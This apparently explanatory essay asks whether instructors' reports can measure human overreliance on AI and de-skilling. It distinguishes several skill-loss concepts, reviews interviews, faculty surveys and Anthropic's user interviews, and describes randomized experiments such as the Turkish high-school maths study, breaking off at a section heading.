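# Can instructors' reports of de-skilling serve as a model for measuring overreliance on AI?

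## Overreliance, de-skilling and how each could be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write essays, debug programs and suggest diagnoses. People who use them for such work may get better results while their own ability to do it weakens or never develops. Companies that run these systems, and regulators that oversee them, may want to know whether this is happening to users. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* summarises an expert review of AI risks, which notes that AI use may alter how people practise and sustain skills over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a paper on experimental design, treats how to measure de-skilling rigorously as an open question.

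Many instructors already report this kind of erosion, including the 13 US computer science teachers interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026). An instructor sees the same people's work for months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and remembers what earlier classes could do. Supervisors, editors and senior clinicians are in a similar position with the people they oversee. If instructors' reports accurately reflect skill, a company could collect comparable reports about its own users. But "eroding abilities" covers several conditions, and a report that is accurate about one may be useless for another.

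### Three conditions that can occur separately

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or depending on it more than its quality warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour distinct from trust. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer because a deadline is close. One of their cases is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six decisions that a language model had invented. The lawyers relied too much on the model on that occasion, but they may not have lost any of their skill at looking up precedents.

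De-skilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An accountant who has used a calculator for twenty years may have become slow at mental arithmetic, even though relying on the calculator is sensible because it is almost never wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that this sort of loss matters little, because the skill is narrow, the tool is dependable and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, which make errors across many subjects and which people use for reasoning, writing and judgment, abilities that many other tasks depend on. The concern about errors weakens as models improve, but even a tool that never failed could de-skill everyone who used it.

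Missed skill formation occurs when someone never builds a skill because the AI did the work they would have learned from. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. Even if the autopilot drives flawlessly, so that the learner accepts no bad output and has no driving ability to lose, the learner still can't drive without it. Medical writers such as Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, in *AI as Teammate* (2026), call this "never-skilling", and they use "mis-skilling" for acquiring a flawed skill that passes for a sound one. Missed skill formation is easier to overlook than de-skilling because there is no earlier score to measure a decline from.

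Whether a person is at risk of losing a skill or of never forming it depends on the task. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar software library is a learner in that domain, while a student may already be an expert in something else. Still, instructors mostly see people learning things for the first time, so when they speak of students losing skills, they will often be describing skills that never formed. A company whose users are mostly experienced professionals would instead need to look for the loss of skills those users already have.

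All three conditions can grow out of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside aid, but researchers have not settled how the conditions affect one another. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reviewed the medical literature and found that some papers name overreliance as the cause of de-skilling and others as a possible consequence. Both are plausible, because doctors who stop checking the machine get less practice, and doctors who have lost the skill can no longer check it. Because either condition can also exist alone, counting how often users accept wrong answers cannot replace testing what they can do on their own.

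### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Learning scientists faced a version of this measurement problem long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that distinguish learning from performance, which an instructor might easily confuse. Performance is what can be observed during or just after practice, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person use the skill much later (retention) or in a new setting (transfer).

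Learning can happen without any visible change in behavior. Someone who rides the bus to work every day learns the route, but nobody finds out until that person has to drive. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze daily for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Up to that day, the late-fed rats made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Because they had been learning the maze all along, their errors then dropped at once to about the level of the rats fed from the start.

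The reverse also happens, and it is the more worrying case for AI. Swimmers who drill one stroke in a single long block tend to improve quickly during the session but retain less than swimmers who keep returning to each stroke. Baddeley and Longman found that British postal workers learned the keystrokes for a new postcode system better when they spread their practice over more days. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that people often misjudge how much they have learned because they go by their performance during practice. Instructors who judge by the practice session can make the same mistake.

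AI makes it easier to mistake performance for skill, because a finished assignment may combine a student's work with a machine's in unknown proportions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that for participants who had asked the AI for help with logic puzzles, predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they did once the help was removed.

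Testing people without the AI is only part of the remedy, because a test on the same afternoon still measures performance. This is why Fan's definition of unassisted capability includes retention over time and transfer to new problems. Early learning theorists also used the speed of relearning as an index, and it should be included here. A single test would give the same score to two radiologists who read scans equally badly on their first morning without AI, but one who is back to normal by Friday has lost much less than one who needs six months.

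### Gap, change and shortfall

Even with a good test in hand, people who talk about AI and skill run together three different numbers. Let *U*₀ be a person's baseline, meaning unassisted performance before a period of AI use. Let *U*₁ be unassisted performance afterwards, and *P*₁ the same person's performance at that later time with the AI available. Let *C*₁ be the unassisted score the person would have reached over the same period without AI. Then:

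- the assisted-unassisted gap is *P*₁ − *U*₁;
- the change from baseline is *U*₁ − *U*₀;
- the shortfall against similar people without AI is *C*₁ − *U*₁.

Two hypothetical students show how far overreliance and de-skilling can diverge. Student A starts a course with a score of 10 out of 100 and ends it scoring 30 unassisted and 100 with AI. Student B starts at 60 and ends at 50 unassisted and 90 with AI.

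| | Baseline | Unassisted, later | With AI, later | Gap | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 10 | 30 | 100 | 70 | +20 |
| Student B | 60 | 50 | 90 | 40 | −10 |

The gap measures how much a person's output would drop today if the AI disappeared, which a hospital planning for a system outage needs to know. It doesn't show whether the person used to be better without the AI. Judging by the gap alone would make Student A the more urgent case, even though A's unassisted score has tripled and B's has fallen. The gap also changes when the AI does. If an older model had brought A only to 80, an upgrade would have widened A's gap by 20 points without any change in A.

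Change from baseline shows B's loss but not the skill A may have failed to gain. Suppose comparable students who worked without AI gained 40 points over the same course. Without AI, A would then have finished at about 50, which is 20 points higher than A's actual score. Comparing A only with A's own past cannot reveal this missed skill formation, because A lost nothing.

B's case also needs a comparison group. If people who start at 60 and never use AI also lose 10 points, perhaps because the course moved to new material and nobody practised the old, then B has lost skill but AI did not cause the loss. If such people normally gain 15 points, B ends up 25 points below them, and the loss of 10 understates the harm.

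*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* formally defines a "skilling effect", which is this shortfall with the sign reversed. It compares how well people decide after repeated assistance is withdrawn with how well they would have decided had they never received it. The paper calls a negative effect de-skilling, so its use of the term also covers skills that never formed. Nobody can observe how well a particular person who received assistance would have decided had they never received it, so researchers have to estimate this from other people, ideally by assigning AI access at random.

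Results are hard to interpret without that comparison, as two examples show. Fan reanalysed records of 181 university students whose scores on assignments with AI available were far above their scores on proctored exams. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a well-known change from baseline in colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI for routine use, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without it. Critics argued that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. A comparison group of doctors who never had the AI would have helped to settle the dispute.

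An instructor's complaint can refer to any of these numbers. "Their homework is excellent and their exams are dreadful" describes a gap. "She could do this in September" describes a change from baseline. "Last year's class, before everyone had a chatbot, could do this by now" gives a rough estimate of a shortfall. That last comparison is valuable because few other sources offer it, though the two classes may differ in much besides AI. A survey that only asks instructors whether AI is harming students' skills will lump all three kinds of answer together.

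### Whether different measures agree

Four kinds of evidence could supply these numbers or stand in for them. A self-report is what users say about their own skill, effort or AI use. An observer report comes from someone who sees another person's work, such as an instructor, supervisor or reviewer. A proctored test, which people take under supervision and without access to AI, measures unassisted performance directly, but only on the tasks it contains. A usage log records what a user asked the system for and received. It can cover millions of everyday conversations but, as Fan stresses, it does not show what those users can do alone.

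One measure of overreliance or de-skilling may be a poor substitute for another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed participants over three waves, during which their confidence in checking answers to simple problems fell from 100% to 86.4%. The paper interprets the fall as erosion of competence at checking. That may be right, but people who have caught an AI in a few mistakes also have good reason to feel less confident, and their checking may have improved. Self-reports of AI use can also be inaccurate. In the small student survey in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), respondents reported much less AI use on graded work for themselves than for their peers. The paper infers underreporting, although respondents may also have overestimated their peers' use.

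Psychologists check for such problems by testing whether there is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing, which they call convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished it from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. If two instructors read the same essays and reach the same verdict, their agreement is closer to reliability. An instructor's rating that matches a proctored test is stronger evidence, provided the instructor had not already seen the test results.

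Campbell and Fiske require not only that measures of the same thing agree, but also that measures of different things differ, which they call discriminant validity. They cite an old set of ratings in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Nobody believes the two are that closely related. The raters had formed a general impression of each teacher and let it influence every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect.

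Campbell and Fiske proposed exposing halo effects by measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait should correlate substantially, and more strongly than measures of different traits made by the same method. They found that published data often failed to meet this standard. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to capture the same qualities. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the peer rating and the test of the *same* trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership behaviour. The two groups' ratings of the same variable agreed more closely than their ratings of unrelated variables for only one of the 11 variables.

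Instructors' reports on AI could have the same flaw, with ratings of overreliance and unassisted skill both reflecting one overall impression of whether a student is strong or weak. That would probably be the case if students rated high on one were almost always rated low on the other, and the overreliance ratings barely correlated with how often students accepted planted errors in an experiment. Collecting only the overreliance ratings would not reveal the problem.

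In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that the original method uses raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error, and offers no formal significance tests. Their update uses several indicators for each trait and estimates the correlations with the error removed. They also argue that differences between sources can themselves be informative. An instructor who watched a student struggle through a project may know things about that student's persistence that a one-hour test does not capture.

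Disagreement between methods doesn't count against either one if they measure different quantities. Student A's instructor could truthfully report steady progress in the same week that tests showed a 70-point gap between the student's scores with and without AI, and a 20-point shortfall against a comparison group. Instructors' reports can be checked against tests only if both measure the same quantity.

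## What instructors report in interviews and surveys

Gu and colleagues interviewed 13 computer science instructors, mainly about how they write and enforce course rules on AI, but the instructors also gave detailed accounts of students who lacked skills they should have had. The researchers asked what the syllabus said, what evidence of rule-breaking instructors looked for and what they did when they found it. They also asked how students' performance had changed since AI tools arrived.

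The instructors worked at nine US institutions and taught courses from introductory programming to advanced electives. Gu and colleagues deliberately selected most of them and found the others by asking interviewees to forward the invitation. Each interview took about an hour over Zoom, and each instructor received $50. People who agree to spend an hour discussing AI policy may well have stronger views on it than colleagues who don't respond.

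Gu and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts, group the labels into themes, and treat the themes as their own interpretation. For that reason, the team did not calculate how often two readers chose the same label. They offer the findings as ideas for later quantitative work, not as representative of any wider population. If five of the 13 instructors describe the same problem, it does not follow that 38% of all instructors have seen it. The team also acknowledges that only the instructors' own accounts support the claims about students.

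The instructors did give concrete examples, though. One had students who earned 100% on assignments and 10% on a test. In a later course, the same instructor's students sometimes could not assign a value to a variable, one of the first things a beginner learns, and the instructor suspected that they had passed the earlier courses by cheating. Another remembered a fairly good student who, late in the semester, did not know whether Java numbers the items in an array from 0 or from 1, which anyone who writes Java regularly would know. In more advanced work, one instructor found that open-ended data visualisation projects had become boring since students began using AI.

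Six instructors said that fewer students came to office hours, and one of them added that more of those who did come brought code they could not explain. Five described an illusion of competence, in which students think they have mastered something when they have not. One of the five said this can happen to a well-meaning student because following an explanation of working code is much easier than writing the code. A student who can follow the explanation may conclude that there is nothing left to learn.

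In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, instructors could mostly only guess at such effects. Sam Lau and Philip Guo interviewed university programming instructors then about how they planned to adapt. According to Gu and colleagues, one fear was that students would skip the practice that builds basic skills. Gu and colleagues conclude from their own interviews that this harm has since occurred and has spread beyond introductory courses. Instructors can now point to particular students and exams, which makes their reports more informative than those of 2023. But instructors who have expected a harm for three years may also blame it for failures they would once have put down to laziness or a bad week.

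### From a failed exam to a conclusion about AI

When an instructor says that AI has kept students from learning to program, the instructor has seen a cue, such as a failed exam, and concluded that the students lack a skill and that AI is the reason. The students may have the skill despite the cue, or they may lack it for reasons unrelated to AI. The table separates the cue from the two conclusions for five of the reports that Gu and colleagues collected, and gives another possible explanation for each cue.

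| What the instructor saw | Conclusion about skill | Conclusion about AI | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on assignments, 10% on a test | The student can't program alone | AI did the assignments | The student panicked, or had never written code on paper |
| Code the student can't explain | The student doesn't understand it | AI wrote it | The student copied it from a website or a friend |
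| A good student's slip over array numbering | The student has had little practice | AI did the practice | The student also uses a language that counts from 1 |
| Fewer students in office hours | Students no longer learn to work through problems | Students ask a chatbot instead | Students get good help elsewhere and learn from it |
| Later-course students who can't assign variables | They never learned the basics | AI carried them through earlier courses | The earlier courses passed weak students anyway |

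The interviews are good evidence that the cues are real. Instructors keep gradebooks, so there is no reason to doubt a report that a student scored 10% after perfect homework. However, interviewees mostly described memorable cases, which are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

The five cues vary a great deal in how well they support a conclusion about skill. A closed-book exam is the strongest, because it shows the instructor what the student can do without AI. Instructors can infer almost nothing from empty office hours, since an absent student might be learning a lot or not at all. A student who can't explain the code on the screen probably doesn't understand it, although nervous students also go blank in front of professors.

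Even exam results are hard to interpret. Nine of the 13 instructors had moved to pen-and-paper exams, mostly to find out what students could do without AI. One of them regretted the change because exam nerves can affect results. Another said they had no time to redesign the course so that students could practise on paper before the final. Students who have spent a semester using an editor that flags mistakes will probably do worse on paper, whether or not they have used AI. If a department switches to paper exams in the same year that its students start using chatbots, scores could fall even if programming skill hasn't changed. One instructor tried to limit the problem by handing out a reference sheet, so that the exam would test problem solving more than memory.

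The conclusion that AI is responsible has the least support. Gu and colleagues collected no records of students' AI use, and the instructors mostly had to infer it from the work. One instructor allowed only techniques covered in class and kept an assignment in which students might use a function they hadn't been taught. About half the class lost marks for using it, and the instructor guessed that maybe half the class was still using AI. This method would have mistaken students who found the function in a textbook for AI users and missed students who used AI but then removed the function.

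A better argument comes from an instructor who compared the present with the past. Before AI, students who had done the programming assignments mostly did well on the exams, so completed assignments were a fair guide to who understood programming. This instructor no longer trusts them. Students also cheated before chatbots, and another interviewee recalled them paying for answers from services such as Chegg and Course Hero. A few cases of perfect homework followed by a failed exam would therefore prove little, but a sharp rise in such cases after 2022 would be much stronger evidence. Several years of gradebooks could show whether there was a rise, but Gu and colleagues did not collect any.

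Even if AI wrote a student's assignments, it may not be why the student lacks the skill. A student who would otherwise have bought the answers would have learned just as little, so none of the shortfall would be due to AI.

Gu and colleagues also distinguish harm to students' learning from harm to instructors' ability to assess it. Perhaps only some students are learning less, but instructors can no longer tell which ones from submitted work. Instructors used as observers would therefore have to rely more on exams and conversations to judge students' skill as students submit AI-written work more often.

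### The same cues, read differently

For *Prompting the Professoriate*, Lopez-Miranda, Timbers and Alexander (2025) held half-hour interviews with 42 instructors of data science and related subjects. The instructors worked at 33 institutions in 10 countries, though most were in the US or Canada. When asked what concerned them about using language models to teach, 57% gave answers that the researchers labelled "de-skilling".

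The label for that figure covers students who skip practice exercises and may never build a basic understanding of the subject, which is missed skill formation rather than de-skilling. The question also asked for concerns, so an instructor who had seen this happen and one who only feared it would both count towards the 57%.

The same instructors were much less alarmed about grades, which they could look up. Of those who answered, 47% had seen no clear change in grades since language models became common, and 37% said they could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, new marking schemes and other changes.

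However, grades can stay stable while skills fall. For example, if assignments and exams each count for half of the final mark, the average mark stays at 75 when AI raises the average assignment score from 80 to 95 and the average exam score falls from 70 to 55. Instructors who had noticed a change described this kind of difference between results under exam conditions and results on work for which students could use a language model. Many had also changed how they assess students, with 55% moving more assessment into the classroom and 34% giving take-home work less weight, which makes grades from different years even harder to compare.

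Instructors interpreted falling attendance at office hours differently. About 11% of the data science instructors who discussed grades mentioned it, as did six of the computer science instructors Gu and colleagues interviewed. One of those computer science instructors thought that students who let AI do their homework no longer knew what to ask, and that some stayed away out of shame. The data science instructors tended to think that students were getting quick help when they needed it, though some regretted the loss of human contact. Neither study tested the students who stayed away.

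Instructors can sometimes see overreliance directly. In the data science interviews, 54% of instructors had found obvious fabrications in submitted work, such as invented formulas, data sets or citations. Like the lawyers whose court brief cited invented decisions, a student who hands in a made-up reference has relied too much on AI but may not lack any skill. Fabrications will also become rarer as models make fewer mistakes, even if students check the output less.

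These 42 instructors were not typical. Lopez-Miranda and colleagues emailed 185 people, many of whom they had found through journals, talks and blogs on teaching, and gave them four weeks in the summer to take part. They used an OpenAI model to draft the labels and make a first pass through the transcripts, then revised the results themselves. They have published the anonymised transcripts, so another researcher could sort the remarks about students' skills into what instructors saw and what they feared.

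### Which skill is missing, and which uses instructors notice

Before instructors can agree that a skill is missing, they have to agree that students need it. In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 computer science students in China to mark in their own chat logs what they had copied and what they had used to learn. They then gave six instructors a written summary of these practices and asked which conflicted with their standards.

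Five of the six objected strongly to essays that students generate with AI and lightly edit. The sixth accepts an essay that a model wrote entirely if the student also submits the prompts, because good prompts show that the student understood the task. Another instructor forbids copied code in courses that teach a programming language but encourages it in software engineering, where coding is only one part of the work. Submitting the same AI-written program would therefore be a sensible way to work in the software engineering course, even though it would avoid the lesson in the language course. A report that students "can't program" is of little use unless the instructor says which skill is missing and whether the course was supposed to teach it.

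Much of what the six instructors said about harm contained no cue. One said that generating literature reviews impairs the ability to gather and synthesise information. Another said that relying on language models for lab reports hinders independent data analysis. Both may be right, but these are general claims about AI and do not describe a student who tried the task alone and failed. This is not surprising, since the instructors were responding to a summary that the researchers had written. One instructor did observe that many undergraduates translate text with AI and don't proofread it carefully, which leads to errors. That is overreliance, and the evidence for it is again in the submitted work.

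The instructors also overlooked some ways of using AI. None of them initially mentioned students using it for project-based learning, although five of the 16 students had supplied chat logs showing this. Only one brought up students who attempt a quiz alone and then ask AI to find their mistakes. After reading about these uses, the instructors endorsed the quiz checking and mostly approved of using AI to come up with project ideas. Lin and colleagues recruited the students and instructors separately, so the instructors may not have taught these students. Still, a copied answer leaves a trace in the submitted work and a brainstorming session usually doesn't, so instructors probably know more about the uses that worry them than about helpful ones.

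Instructors often complain about students' debugging, perhaps because it is hard to debug code without understanding it. Faculty in the focus groups for *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026) said that many students struggle to debug AI-generated code because they lack the fundamentals. This report is more specific than most because it identifies both a task and the knowledge that students lack. But even good programmers find it difficult to debug somebody else's code. To know whether the fundamentals are missing, an instructor would need to see the same students debug code they had written themselves.

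The most consistent worry in those focus groups was that students might unintentionally become overreliant, and that this could stall or even damage their critical thinking. Only damage would count as de-skilling, since a stall would be missed skill formation. Faculty had little reason to distinguish the two, because a teacher would respond to both in much the same way, but a researcher would need to distinguish them when choosing a comparison group.

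Teachers whose students use little AI could help show whether AI is causing the widening difference between homework and exams. If they reported the same widening, the cause would probably be something else. *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* (Michel, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 high school educators in rural parts of Arizona, Maine and North Carolina, some of whom were glad that their schools' technological isolation had given them a temporary buffer against AI. The study examined how educators use AI and what they want from it, and did not compare isolated schools with others on this question. Such a comparison would be rough, because isolated schools often have less money and fewer staff, and their students may use chatbots at home.

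### Faculty surveys and forecasts

A few dozen interviews can't establish how widespread an opinion is. Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge* reports a survey of 1,057 US faculty members that the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University conducted in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 95% said generative AI will increase students' overreliance on AI tools, and 90% said it will diminish students' critical thinking.

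Both figures come from a set of questions about the *future* impact of AI, so the 90% would include any professor who expects students' thinking to decline but hasn't seen it happen. The figures therefore don't show that nine in ten professors have already seen a decline.

The headline figures also combine strong and mild expectations. Of the respondents, 90% expected some harm to critical thinking, and 66% expected a lot. The report's foreword uses the 90% figure and its introduction says two-thirds, so two people could quote the same survey and appear to disagree.

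From the way Watson and Rainie present the results, the questions also seem to have specified the direction of AI's effect and asked respondents only to rate its strength. For creativity, the published answers range from increasing it "a lot or some" to affecting it "not much or not at all", with no sign of an option for AI reducing it. If the question about critical thinking worked the same way, a professor who expected AI to improve students' thinking could only answer that it would do little harm.

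Other questions concerned the present. When asked about cheating on their campus, 78% said it had increased since AI tools became widely available, and 18% did not know. In their own courses, 73% said they had dealt with academic integrity problems involving AI. That figure is closer to an observer report than any of the forecasts, but it measures rule-breaking rather than de-skilling. A student can learn too little in a course that permits AI, and a student who cheats may already have the skill. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as cheating. Just over half (52%) thought it was cheating to follow a detailed AI-generated outline when writing a paper, while the rest considered this legitimate or weren't sure.

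Faculty also judged the previous spring's graduates, and 63% considered them not very or not at all prepared to use generative AI at work. They were assessing real people on a particular ability, but that ability was working *with* AI, so their answers can't show whether the graduates would manage without it.

Watson and Rainie call their sample non-scientific because it consisted of faculty the association already knew, and they warn against generalising from it. A better sample would give a more accurate picture of what US faculty expect, but it would still record expectations rather than observations. Many of the forecasts may well draw on experience, since many respondents had handled AI cases in their own courses, but readers cannot tell from the published answers which ones do.

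Answers are less uniform when surveys ask about particular tasks. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, mainly surveyed students at Middlebury College. In February 2026 they separately surveyed 51 undergraduates and 50 college instructors from outside that sample, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Both groups said whether using AI for each of ten academic tasks decreases student learning, increases it or has no effect. The table gives the results for six of the tasks and the average of all ten.

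| Task | Students: decreases learning | Students: increases learning | Instructors: decreases learning | Instructors: increases learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing essays | 78.4% | 13.7% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| Editing essays | 45.1% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| Summarising texts | 27.5% | 47.1% | 56.0% | 28.0% |
| Proofreading | 33.3% | 43.1% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Coding help | 39.2% | 43.1% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
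| Explaining concepts | 23.5% | 70.6% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 42.5% | 34.5% | 48.4% | 27.4% |

Instructors were somewhat more negative than students on average, but with about 50 people in each group, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups thought that AI-written essays harm learning and that AI explanations help it. Coding drew many complaints in the interviews, but instructors were no more negative about it than students. The groups disagreed most clearly about using AI to summarise texts, which 56.0% of instructors but only 27.5% of students thought reduces learning. Perhaps instructors assign readings so that students practise working through them, while students want to know the content.

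The instructors also distinguished between less effort and less learning. When a student has AI explain a concept, 76% thought the student's effort goes down and 60% thought learning goes up, so at least 36% must have thought both. An instructor who sees students struggling less has therefore not necessarily seen them learning less, even by other instructors' standards.

These are still beliefs rather than observations, since Contractor and Reyes asked people to imagine a college assignment. But they suggest that a general question about critical thinking obscures differences between uses of AI. One professor may answer it with AI-written essays in mind and another with AI explanations of difficult concepts, so the two could give opposite answers even if they agree about both uses.

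### Witnessed and expected harm in Anthropic's interviews

None of these faculty surveys separates harm people have seen from harm they anticipate. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* does, though its respondents were AI users in general, not only instructors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also classified the answers, including whether people who mentioned a benefit or harm had experienced it firsthand or only expected it.

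About 17% of respondents raised cognitive atrophy as a harm. Roughly half of them (8% of all respondents) had seen it, and the rest (9%) expected it. Firsthand experience was far more common with some other harms. For example, 79% of those who said AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions had run into the problem themselves.

Of the teachers surveyed, 24% had noticed signs of cognitive atrophy, compared with 19% of academics, 16% of students and 4% of tradespeople. This appears to support the classroom reports, because people whose work involves watching others learn were the most likely to have noticed such signs.

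It is less clear what the teachers had seen, because Anthropic's category of cognitive atrophy combines overreliance, de-skilling and missed skill formation. It includes skill loss through overreliance, intellectual passivity, students bypassing learning and a decline in critical thinking. It is also unclear whom the teachers were describing. Anthropic writes that educators had witnessed atrophy "presumably in their students", but the category would also fit a teacher who has stopped writing lesson plans and now finds it difficult. The 24% may therefore combine observer reports with self-reports, and the published figures do not separate them.

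The classification also adds some uncertainty. Anthropic's rule was to count firsthand observations and exclude news reports. This is sensible but hard to apply to a passing comment. When a teacher remarked that students no longer think for themselves, for example, Claude had to decide whether the teacher was describing their own class or repeating a common opinion.

The respondents were also active Claude users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. Anthropic acknowledges that this, and the decision to ask about hopes before concerns, may have made the answers more positive. The interviews exclude instructors who refuse to use AI, a sizeable group given that 26% of the faculty whom Watson and Rainie surveyed never used generative AI. These instructors may be more inclined to see harm in their students, or less able to recognise how students are using the tools.

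The 24% of teachers who had witnessed atrophy and the 90% of faculty who predicted weaker critical thinking answered different questions, so the gap between the two figures does not show that most of the concern is imaginary. Watson and Rainie named the harm and asked for a rating. Anthropic's interviewer asked an open question about how AI might develop in ways contrary to what the person values, so a teacher had to think of cognitive atrophy unprompted. The other 76% of teachers include people who had seen it but talked about something else.

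Anthropic suggests that the figure is low among tradespeople because AI may help most when people choose to learn, whereas students in institutions are more likely to use it as a shortcut. Consistent with this, 45% of tradespeople said they had experienced learning benefits. But tradespeople also have fewer opportunities than teachers to notice atrophy in others, and this alone could produce a large difference between the two groups.

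Suppose 1% of AI users show clear signs of atrophy, whatever their occupation. An electrician who can only report on herself has a 1% chance of having seen it. If cases are independent, a teacher with 30 students has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of having at least one affected student, and a lecturer with 100 students has about a 63% chance. Teachers would then report atrophy far more often than electricians, even though students were no more prone to it than anyone else. To estimate how common the problem is, an interviewer would have to ask each teacher how many students they have and how many of them show signs of atrophy.

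## Experiments that take the AI away and test the person

Researchers can estimate the shortfall that AI causes, *C*₁ − *U*₁, by letting some people practise with AI and others without it, then giving both groups the same test without AI and comparing their average scores. Instructors can only guess at the shortfall by comparing this year's class with an earlier one.

### How the design works

Suppose researchers want to know how a chatbot affects people learning to solve equations. They first give everyone a baseline test without AI, because someone who finishes with a low score may have started with one. Then they randomly choose who gets the chatbot. If people chose for themselves, weaker students might be more eager to use it and would then do worse on the final test even if the chatbot had done no harm. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability, motivation and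 everything else. Small groups can still differ by chance, and the baseline scores help researchers correct for that.

Both groups then practise the same material for the same length of time, so that neither does better just because it studied more. The result also depends on what the group without AI uses instead. A chatbot may look very helpful compared with no resources, but much less so compared with a good textbook or a search engine.

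After the practice, the researchers remove the AI and give everyone the same test. The score then excludes the AI's contribution, provided people stop using it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe how hard this was to ensure with programmers they recruited online. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

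If the difference is still there a week later, a passing state such as irritation at losing the chatbot can't explain it. A transfer test, which uses new kinds of problems, rules out the possibility that people only memorised steps from the practice set. Few experiments include all of this. Wu and colleagues, for example, tested people without AI before and after the practice phase of their logic-puzzle experiment, but measured only short-term effects.

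### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions in late 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems on it and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

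The researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. Because the school had placed pupils in those classes at random, this was much like assigning pupils individually. Practice and exam marks both counted towards grades, so pupils had a reason to try. The researchers did not test pupils on the topics beforehand, but the analysis accounts for each pupil's grades from the year before.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who never had AI, while the tutor group did not score detectably lower. Percentage differences can sound dramatic when scores are low, so the table converts the estimates in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to marks out of 100.

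| Practised with | Practice mark | Exam mark | Practice minus exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 | −3.7 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | 15.4 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | 32.8 |

The tutor group's marks halved between practice and the exam, yet those pupils did about as well on the exam as pupils who had never used AI. The open-chatbot group had a much smaller drop but was the only one that had clearly learned less. Instructors who treat excellent homework followed by a poor exam as the sign of a missing skill would therefore have worried most about the wrong group.

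The harm from the open chatbot would also have been hard to notice. It was about five marks, and pupils' exam marks varied so much (a standard deviation of 28) that the average of a class of 25 would move by five or six marks by chance. One computer science instructor described perfect homework and failed exams, a far more extreme result than this average effect, perhaps because a whole course of AI use does more damage than a few sessions, or because instructors remember the worst cases.

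The best estimate for the tutor is a loss of 0.4 marks. The margin of error runs from a loss of about three marks to a gain of about two, so the result doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

The open chatbot may have had its effect because pupils copied its answers. In the chat logs, the message pupils sent most often was a request for the answer, and pupils who copied a solution without following it would learn little from it, whether or not it was correct. The chatbot could also have taught pupils wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. But its errors of reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on pupils' marks for the matching exam problem.

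### Fractions and giving up

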